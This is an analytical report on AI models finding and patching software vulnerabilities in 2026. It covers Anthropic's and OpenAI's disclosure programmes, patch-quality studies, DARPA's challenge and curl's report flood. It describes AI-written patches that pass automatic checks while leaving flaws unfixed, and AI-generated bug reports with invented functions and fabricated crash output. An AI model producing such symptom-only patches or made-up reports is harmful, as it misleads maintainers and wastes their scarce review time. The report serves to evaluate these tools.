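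At first the partners also had to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics objected that this left smaller organisations exposed, and Anthropic then let partners share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices, as Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes. The change matters especially for open-source software, because a flaw that a bank finds in its copy of a shared library is also in everyone else's.

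### Was Mythos Preview better at finding flaws?

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, and few of them could test it because access was restricted. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

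The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Existing tests were too easy to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 organisations. These exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and an organisation that searches much harder will find more flaws even with an old model. Epoch AI concluded that the gain on a fixed budget was uncertain. It thought the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

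Results from the download tool curl support the sceptics. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one new low-severity vulnerability. Four other findings were not vulnerabilities, though one was a real bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is only one project, and it had been searched unusually thoroughly. Epoch AI also cites the security startup AISLE, which claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence if the models were given only the relevant code, because in Heelan's runs o3 did much worse when it had to look through more code.

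One of Anthropic's own tests comes closer to a fair comparison because it gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. Crashes are only a rough measure, and an attempt may cost more with one model than with the other. Still, the results show a moderate gain in finding faults and a very large one in exploiting them, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion.

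### Who checks Anthropic's reports?

Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws itself, and had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that outside professionals validated every report before Anthropic sent it. Six security firms now do this work by reproducing each flaw, judging how serious it is and writing the report for the maintainer.

Most reports have not gone through them. The table compares the latest counts from Anthropic (2026) with those from May. Some of the May counts come from the company's update, and others come from the dashboard as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

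| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them. On its dashboard, it now lists such requests as only one of the reasons and warns that these reports may contain false positives. Yet its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, states that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding it reports. That is hard to reconcile with the 3,225 of 5,087 reports sent this way, unless Anthropic's own staff check most of them.

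The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94%. The confirmed findings include real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also receive the most serious findings first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through the firms, partly because nobody had the capacity to report the others. About three-quarters of the suspected flaws had neither gone through a firm's review nor reached a maintainer.

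By November maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. Anthropic had given three explanations for the low share in May: many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. About two-thirds of the reports date from after May, so their recency may still partly explain the low share.

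Anthropic's severity ratings have proved less reliable than its claims that the bugs are real. In April its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May the reviewers, mostly the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62%. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

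The maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide to how serious a flaw is. Maintainers might play down flaws in their own software, but they also know how people use it. Engineers at Trail of Bits, who work with OpenAI's models, found that models rate everything as critical unless they have guidance about the particular project.

Garrity also found that developers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the detailed list behind it had 202. Garrity doubted the high confirmation rate too, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited one. But the record-keeping was clearly imperfect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November, mainly because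 many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. Some maintainers had presumably received two reports of the same flaw.

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called it "a big problem" that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic's answer is to publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, calculated from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can check that the two match. This prevents Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding, but until the description is released, the fingerprint can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

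### Patch the Planet

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 with Trail of Bits, which committed its entire research staff to the first phase. Work on each project begins with the maintainers explaining what help they want. Engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models. Before they submit a security issue, they reproduce it, check it against the project's rules on what counts as a vulnerability, remove duplicates and correct the severity. OpenAI considers this review essential because its models still produce many false positives.

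The first week covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits proposed 64 patches, of which maintainers merged 37, and publicly reported 51 issues, according to its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of the work was not security fixes. For example, python.org got an automatic check of the scripts that build and test its code, and the messaging program SimpleX got fixes to how it restarts. Trail of Bits suggested that its best contributions might be neither bug fixes nor security fixes.

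The public figures also leave out most of the private reports. Engineers privately reported a group of flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, who wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

By early November the programme covered 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reports 2,055 issues and patches for 679 of them. Of those patches, 472 had been merged and the other 207 were awaiting a decision. The figures show no rejected patches, so either maintainers had rejected none or the count leaves them out. It is also unclear whether the 2,055 issues include any of the 948 kernel flaws.

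Maintainers had merged fixes for 23% of these issues, about twice the share of Anthropic's reports that led to a patch. This is poor evidence that OpenAI's models are better, because the projects had asked for help, the engineers wrote many of the patches, and some of the 2,055 issues may be ordinary bugs.

### Who decides when to publish?

The two programmes offer a project quite different arrangements.

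| | Anthropic's open-source search | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a finding first | One of six outside firms, but for most reports no outside firm | A Trail of Bits engineer |
| Who writes the patch | Usually the maintainers, sometimes starting from a draft by Claude | Often a Trail of Bits engineer, if the maintainers want that |
| Who decides on publication | Anthropic, under its own deadlines | The maintainers, with some exceptions |
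| What the project receives | A report labelled as AI-generated and, where available, a draft patch | A week of an engineer's time, patches, tests, six months of ChatGPT Pro and credits for OpenAI's models |

For now, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the limit will fall to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details.

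The new limit of thirty days is short for a volunteer with a job. Anthropic's report in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average makes the limit look more generous than it is, because the average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet, which are most of them. The policy softens the deadline with commitments to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many findings, and generally to accept the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity.

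OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. According to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, the maintainer does not reply or does not act diligently enough. It may also do so to protect its own interests. Maintainers therefore have more say than under Anthropic's rules, but they cannot be sure when OpenAI will publish without their consent.

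A project that receives reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has to deal with three sets of rules. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, launched Akrites on 25 June to reduce this burden. Akrites offers important projects a shared security response team and a single standard way of receiving reports, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Its roughly 20 founding members include all three companies.

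### Two critical flaws in PHP

In August 2026, as part of Patch the Planet, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP that was too dangerous for the usual procedure. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use this programming language. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and another critical one. Either could let an attacker run code on a website's server. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) credits Calif with both, but OpenAI claims only one for its own programme.

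PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared defences that could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. The group tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, which took about two months. That is far longer than the Linux kernel's 14-day limit, though the two months include writing the fixes.

The secrecy lasted almost until the patches came out. According to Krazit, the process then broke down "at the moment of truth", and many sites went offline as a precaution. Companies around the world rushed to install the patches on 21 October. Secrecy could never have fully protected them, because an attacker could have found the same flaw that two groups of defenders did.

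OpenAI used the experience to propose a plan for future flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Some of the affected organisations get a head start. A Linux distribution might backport the fix, for instance, while a security company writes filters that block attacks.
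3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several White House offices.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the patch.

The maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before the release. The plan advises them to consider how many people an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. These criteria can conflict, since a large hosting company protects millions of sites but also has many employees who could leak the information. Each stage before the release adds more people who know. A hobbyist with one small website would probably learn of the flaw on release day, at the same time as any attacker who did not already know.

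OpenAI concedes that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and has asked maintainers and operators how to balance early warning against the risk of leaks. Under the plan, the group must revisit the timetable if a leak happens. That might have given people an agreed way to respond to the problem with PHP, though it would not have prevented it.

Zorz also reports OpenAI's more radical idea of continuously scanning the whole internet and either warning the owners of vulnerable sites or patching the sites directly. Direct patching would help the hobbyist most, but it would let somebody else change software on the hobbyist's server, and the regressions in rsync show how that could go wrong.

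### Z.ai's 2,436 findings

Chinese companies have started to publish large totals too. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, which had just introduced its model GLM-5.3, opened a disclosure site for flaws found with its models. It claimed more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The total covers Z.ai's GLM models as a group, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them.

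Four days later, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the site listed 2,436 findings, including 1,097 of high or critical severity. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, so outsiders could examine only about 2%. One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of the findings. This suggests that security firms used the models and passed on what they found, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results or how many maintainers had received a report.

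GLM-5.3 can probably find real flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, it solved 105 of 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, while its predecessor solved 29 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. But a model can do well on such a test and still produce many false reports. Embargoes are normal, and Anthropic also withholds most of its details, but it publishes counts of the flaws that outside firms confirmed and of those that maintainers patched. Without similar numbers from Z.ai, its total is best read as a count of suspected flaws.

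### What maintainers get out of it

All of these companies benefit from large flaw counts. A count of 10,000 serious flaws supports Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, and it is also good advertising. OpenAI sells access to the models that Trail of Bits uses, and six free months of ChatGPT Pro may turn some maintainers into paying customers. Suspected flaws are also the easiest thing to count and the least useful to a maintainer, who has to deal with each one.

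There is also good evidence that projects benefit. Trail of Bits publishes comments from maintainers. One reported nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in a project that had already been through a professional audit and "countless" AI searches. Another wrote that all the findings were correct and the patches needed only minor changes. The same maintainer found that other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about what the project considers a security problem. Trail of Bits chose these comments, so they don't show how typical the experience was, but they are specific enough to take seriously.

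Much of the maintainers' praise is for work done by people. They liked the first conversation about where to look, the realistic severity ratings and having someone else sort the results. Anthropic's programme provides less of this help per project, and some maintainers on its list have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Giving each of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list an engineer for a week would take about 13 years of one engineer's work. At a hypothetical $500,000 per engineer per year, that would cost $6.5 million, far less than the $100 million in credits for Glasswing. Suitable engineers may be harder to find than the money, and a week is often too short. Even in Patch the Planet, 1,376 of the 2,055 issues still had no patch.

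## How good are the fixes that AI models write?

Many of those issues still have no patch because maintainers can't yet merge what an AI model writes without checking it. Models can now usually stop a known crash, but in two sets of tests published in 2026, a third or more of the patches that seemed to work failed a closer check. The best evidence comes from experiments on old or planted flaws. There is very little data on how many AI-written patches in real projects were correct.

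### What a good fix has to do

A good security fix removes the cause of the flaw without breaking valid uses. It also follows the project's conventions so that other developers can maintain it. Someone has to understand the change well enough to take responsibility for it if it causes problems later.

In an invented example, a photo program lets each photo have a caption, which the file format limits to 1,000 characters. One function copies the caption into a block of memory with room for only 200 characters, without checking the caption's length. Somebody opens a photo with a 300-character caption, the program crashes, and the photo becomes the reproducer in a bug report.

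A hasty patch makes the viewer skip any photo whose caption is longer than 200 characters. That stops the crash, but the print command still overwrites memory because it uses the same copying function. The patch also prevents the owner from viewing a photo whose caption was valid. A better patch changes the copying function so that it reserves as much memory as the caption needs and rejects captions over 1,000 characters.

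| Test | Viewer skips long captions | Copying function repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Open the photo from the bug report | No crash | No crash |
| Run the existing tests, all with short captions | Pass | Pass |
| Print the same photo | Overwrites memory | Works |
| Show a valid 300-character caption | Photo missing | Works |

An automatic check that used only the first two tests would accept both patches. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it stops the crash and passes the program's functional tests (*PatchIsland*, 2026), but a plausible patch can still be wrong.

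People also write incomplete patches. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists flaws in three popular Python packages, PyYAML, Pillow and Django, that resulted from incomplete repairs of earlier flaws. The one in PyYAML let attackers run their own code. An error rate for AI patches therefore doesn't show that AI is worse than people unless researchers measure human patches in the same way.

### How many patches only stop the crash?

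*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured the gap between plausible and correct patches on 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. The researchers asked an agent to patch each bug, given the faulty code and a description of the bug. They then checked whether the program still built, whether the reproducer still crashed it in any of ten attempts, and whether the existing tests still passed.

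Their last check used tests that the project's developers had added when they fixed the bug themselves. The agent never saw these tests, which cover inputs similar to the one that caused the crash. The table gives the results for three of Anthropic's models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
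| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests caught few of the failures.

One of the bugs was in PHP's range function, which makes a list of the values between two limits. It crashed on certain mixtures of data types. A patch that rejected every mixture of numbers and text would stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but it would break programs that rely on the mixtures PHP deliberately allows, such as a number and a piece of text containing a digit. The developers' own fix keeps these mixtures working, and their new test checks one of them.

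Le and colleagues found that the share of patches that stopped the crash rose by 12.5 percentage points between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, and the share that passed the developers' tests, a harder standard, rose by about 17. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that newer models have become better at suppressing symptoms but not at satisfying the developers' tests.

The 60.7% is also only a rough measure of correctness. A developers' test can be too narrow, for example if it requires one particular result where another would do, so some of the failed patches may have been acceptable. On the other hand, the models may have seen some of the real fixes during training, and the researchers chose bugs with clean reproducers and good tests, which are probably easier than average. The study can't be used to compare AI with people, because the researchers kept only bugs for which the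 developers' patch passed every check.

OpenAI's system drafted 948 patches for the Linux kernel. If those patches failed as often as Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches did, about 310 would need more work. The true number could be much lower, since OpenAI used a model specialised in security.

### Why published success rates differ so much

Earlier studies found much lower success rates. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tested ten language models and three agents on real vulnerabilities, and ran both security and functional tests on their patches. The best succeeded on 23.0% of the tasks. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) rated 24.8% of about 320 patches as fully correct, and found that just over half neither removed the flaw nor kept the program working.

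Patches of that kind do little harm, because any decent test will catch them. More worrying are the 10% of patches in *Why LLMs Fail* that passed every functional test but left the flaw exploitable. The share was highest for permission flaws, at 35%. A program that lets the wrong person open a file otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests miss the flaw.

The studies used different bugs, models and tests, so the rise from 23% to 60.7% shouldn't be read as a year's progress. Small changes in the set-up can also change the results a lot. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, it stopped the crash for 92% of the C and C++ bugs, up from 72%. The share of bugs for which its fixes passed the developers' tests rose less, from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25.

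For bugs in the Go language, a readable reproducer had a similar effect. It raised the share of fixes that stopped the crash from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. This kind of help mostly made the agent better at passing the check it had been told about.

Agents can also look up a fix instead of working it out. In one trial with web access, an agent found the real fix online, followed it and passed every test. In another, an agent found a nearly identical earlier repair in the project's history. A human programmer would sensibly do the same in ordinary work, but it makes test scores overstate how well agents would fix new flaws, which have no published fix yet.

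### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Planted flaws avoid this problem. DARPA used them in its AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. The seven finalists each built a system that combined language models with fuzzers and other tools. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues, who had access to the teams' code and the organisers' records, give the most detailed account in *SoK* (2026).

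For the scored part of the final, the organisers put 63 flaws into copies of 24 open-source projects written in C and Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most were new flaws based on historical ones, so a model could not have memorised the repair. A patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two, because a patch saves developers more work.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found, though DARPA's page gives the 68% as a share of the flaws found. CyberScoop and others reported lower rates because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63.

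The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, while a maintainer may need weeks. Teams spent about $152 per task. The 43 patches came from seven systems combined, so a project that used only one of them would have received fewer. Some systems crashed or ran out of disk space partway through the final.

The systems also submitted many wrong patches. The organisers checked the patches by hand after the final. The winner, Team Atlanta, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, had 79.2%. Theori, which came third, had 31.7%, and a team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain had 23.3%. Most of the errors by Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges. Shellphish got every patch right, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to strict filtering and to the particular flaws it patched. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's own account, gives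 a lower patch success rate of 72.1%, probably because it also counts flaws the system failed to repair.

The scoring rules may have encouraged some of the guessing. A team that got half its submissions on a challenge wrong lost only about 6% of its points for that challenge. Theori's penalties still dropped it from second place to third. A volunteer maintainer would have been much less tolerant of wrong patches, because they would have had to read them all.

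### What the experts found wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. MultiRetrieval searches the code and writes a patch in a short loop. Both agents had better conditions than the contestants, with a working reproducer, a crash report and several attempts for each flaw. Two human experts then reviewed the patches that passed all the automatic checks.

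| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Rejected by the experts | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

A project that chose its tool by the number of tests passed would have picked MultiRetrieval, even though expert review found that it produced more bad patches.

Some rejected patches treated only the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would often add a fixed limit on repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches, like the hasty patch to the photo program, were incomplete because they fixed the route shown in the crash report but not other routes to the same mistake.

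Others changed what the program did for ordinary users. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In a file-compression library, the agent's patch was meant to stop links inside an archive from leading outside the permitted folder, but it also rewrote harmless links. The rsync fixes that broke people's backups dealt with the same kind of problem. A few patches introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak.

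The agents did best on simple, well-known types of repair, such as adding a length check near where the program crashed, and worst when the cause was far from the crash or the repair needed special knowledge. In one Wireshark challenge, for example, the agents confused the length a network message claimed to have with the length the program had verified. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

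Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model usage, and experts spent a person-week reviewing them. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 40 hours of review would cost $4,000, more than 30 times as much as generating the patches. Better models may make fewer errors, but someone still has to check every patch to find the bad ones.

In the final, the systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches were for Java programs, and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. On either count, the systems patched a smaller share of the real flaws than of the planted ones, but with so few real flaws, it is hard to tell why.

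### Google's CodeMender

Google's agent CodeMender has been writing patches for real projects since 2025. When Google DeepMind announced the agent that October, its researchers said that projects had already accepted 72 of the security fixes in six months, including some projects with up to 4.5 million lines of code (The Hacker News, 2025). People reviewed every patch before submitting it (Google DeepMind, 2025).

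Maintainers accepted 72 of the agent's fixes, which shows that it can write patches they will take. The announcement's figure doesn't show how often it does so, because it leaves out the patches that reviewers discarded and those that the projects rejected. Patch the Planet's count of 472 merged patches has a similar limitation. Engineers wrote or checked those patches first, so both figures measure the combined work of models and people.

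Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender's patches to some of the reports from its fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the process. OSS-Fuzz finds a crash in a C or C++ program and passes the details to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes at once and writes a patch. The system tests the patch in isolation, checking that the program compiles, the crash is gone and the functional tests still pass. Google's engineers review the patch before a maintainer sees it.

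Starting from a fuzzer's crash is a good idea because it nearly guarantees that the bug is real. But the automatic tests are much the same as those that wrong patches passed in the studies by Le and by Zhang. The engineers' review is therefore an important safeguard, but Google calls it temporary, for the test phase. If Google drops it without a better automatic check, maintainers will have to spot the plausible but wrong patches themselves. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

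Projects can opt out of the patches, and Google withholds them from projects whose rules restrict AI-written code. SQLite's developers don't accept such code, so Google presumably won't send them patches.

Google also began offering CodeMender to its cloud customers in July. In that version, a language model judges whether a patch would disrupt the program's existing functions, and customers can describe their coding style for the agent to follow. A developer has to approve each patch before it goes into the code (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*).

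### AI fixes in the Linux kernel

The evidence from the kernel is mainly remarks by a few senior developers. In March 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman told The Register about a trial batch of AI-written patches, some right and some wrong. By April he was running what appeared to be an AI-assisted fuzzing tool. He kept the resulting work in a branch named "clanker", a rude word for a robot, according to Slashdot's *Greg Kroah-Hartman Tests New 'Clanker T1000' Fuzzing Tool for Linux Patches* (2026).

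The first three patches from this "gkh_clanker" work were for ksmbd, the file-sharing server in which Heelan had found his flaw, and related code. Kroah-Hartman, one of the most experienced people in the project, told other developers only that the patches "pass my very limited testing here". He was offering them as proposals for the area's maintainers to check.

Linus Torvalds has both complained about AI-written fixes and welcomed them. Shortly before one release in 2026, he was unhappy about the large number of late and often trivial changes. He also objected that AI-generated fixes often added bloat to the kernel without addressing the underlying problem, TechSpot reported. Bloat is partly a matter of style, but it also makes more work for developers, who have to read and maintain every extra line.

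By 8 November Torvalds was more hopeful. Announcing the second test version of Linux 7.4, he wrote that various "AI fixes" had driven much of the work, and that from then on "we can just take it for granted". He also passed on a report from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF (the part of the kernel that lets users run small programs inside it), that BPF fixes were now outpacing new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that this might be starting to change (Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026)).

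It isn't clear how many of these fixes an AI wrote. An "AI fix" could be a patch that a model wrote, or a patch that a person wrote for a bug that a model found. According to the headline of *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, from Tom's Hardware, BPF had more AI-written fixes than bug reports, but Linuxiac says only that there were more fixes than bug reports. About 5% of the commits in Linux 7.2 have "Assisted-by" tags, which gives little support to the idea that AI writes most kernel fixes, even allowing for missing tags.

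The BPF news is also about speed and doesn't show that the fixes are good. Suppose developers receive 100 reports in a month and merge 120 fixes. If every fix works, the backlog shrinks by 20. If one fix in six is wrong, about Team Atlanta's error rate, the backlog doesn't shrink. To judge the quality of the fixes, someone would have to follow a batch of AI-written patches for several months, count how many needed a second repair, and compare the count with that for a similar batch written by people.

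### Who answers for an AI-written patch?

The kernel's developers accept AI-written code from contributors who disclose their use of AI, understand the code and take responsibility for it. Hill summarises these main duties in *Linux 7.1 lands with Torvalds calling AI-fueled kernel patches the new normal*. Contributors disclose their use of AI with the "Assisted-by" tag, which names the tool.

Every kernel patch also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. An AI tool may not add this line, because it can't give a legal assurance. The line also gives maintainers a named person to ask if the patch causes trouble later.

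Torvalds expects contributors to do more than add a signature. In a message from May quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026), he told people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation, write a patch as well and "add some real value" on top of what the tool did. He criticized people who send in random reports without understanding them.

These rules are sensible but hard to enforce. A maintainer can see that someone signed a patch but not whether they understood it, and a contributor who leaves out the tag is unlikely to be caught. The signature works best when the signer cares about their reputation in the project. It offers less protection against a stranger who sends one patch and never answers follow-up questions, which leaves the maintainer who merges the patch responsible for it.

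Careful human review is therefore still the main protection, and it is slow. Kernel developers have begun to use AI tools for part of that work, such as Sashiko, which reviews proposed patches. Torvalds attributed many of the fixes in one August test version to "review by various AI tools", according to Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*. Such a tool could have flagged that the print command in the photo program still used the faulty function. It costs little to run on every patch, including those written by people.

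The AI Cyber Challenge offers only weak evidence on how well AI catches bad patches. Three of the seven finalists had a language model judge their own system's patches. Shellphish did this for every patch and got none wrong, but Team Atlanta, which also used a judge, got about one in six wrong. The Fuzzing Brain team, which had the lowest reported accuracy, used the judge only for patches written without a reproducer. Trail of Bits did nearly as well as Team Atlanta without one. Most of the more accurate systems also tested their patches against several crashing inputs, and Shellphish ran a fuzzer on the repaired program for five minutes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these methods separately, so we can't tell from their results how much the AI review contributed.

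## How have maintainers dealt with the flood of AI-generated reports?

Maintainers have faced two problems with AI-generated reports. Some reports describe flaws that don't exist, and maintainers can dismiss most of these by asking for proof. Others are correct but arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. Asking for proof does little to help with these, because someone still has to judge how serious each flaw is, fix it and explain it to users. The download tool curl mostly had the first problem until early 2026 and has had the second since then. The Linux kernel's private security list went through the same change at about the same time.

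### Invented flaws at curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and has worked on it full-time since 2019. Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles use it to transfer data, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project used to run a bug bounty, paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project was receiving three or four reports a week in mid-2025, and that a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them.

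A bug bounty makes sense when finding a flaw takes days of skilled work, because the money persuades people to do it. Once a language model could write a convincing report in minutes, people could try for the reward without doing the work. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October 2026 talk, examines one such report, which named a function that did not exist and included a made-up crash and debugger output.

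Stenberg first tried milder measures, LWN reports. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. On 1 February 2026 the project closed the bounty and left HackerOne, the website through which it had received reports. The project returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty, because handling reports on the code-hosting site GitHub had not worked well enough. From then on, worthless reports were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

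Better tools probably explain most of the improvement in reports to curl, because reports to other projects improved over the same winter. In the March 2026 thread started by hanno (2026), a developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, wrote that the quality of such reports had "skyrocketed late last year", before curl stopped paying bounties. Ending the bounty may still have driven off some people who were only guessing for money. It seems to have done curl little harm, since by April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 without paying for any of them.

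### Accurate reports, and too many of them

Stenberg wrote in the same thread that curl was seeing "lots of accurate finds" made with AI tools. In April he said that 15% to 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. He also asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the change, and people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they had. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed the change were more likely to answer, but it shows that curl was not the only project affected.

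On 14 May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. For several days in October, the project received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

Each report takes hours or days to handle, and good ones take longer than bad ones. Someone has to check the claim, decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability, write a patch, find out which versions are affected, write an advisory and keep the reporter informed. If a report takes four hours on average, ten a day would take 40 hours, or five people working full-time. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week before the flood. In May he wrote that his wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his hours, and that he was worried about his teammates.

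Producing findings costs much less than checking them. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much. The company benefits from making unsorted findings look expensive, but the same arithmetic applies to any project that receives them.

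In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. If he ignored AI-assisted reports, as people who object to AI often advise, he would therefore be ignoring every report, including those of real vulnerabilities. Some of curl's developers also sell support and have a contractual duty to their customers to keep the program secure.

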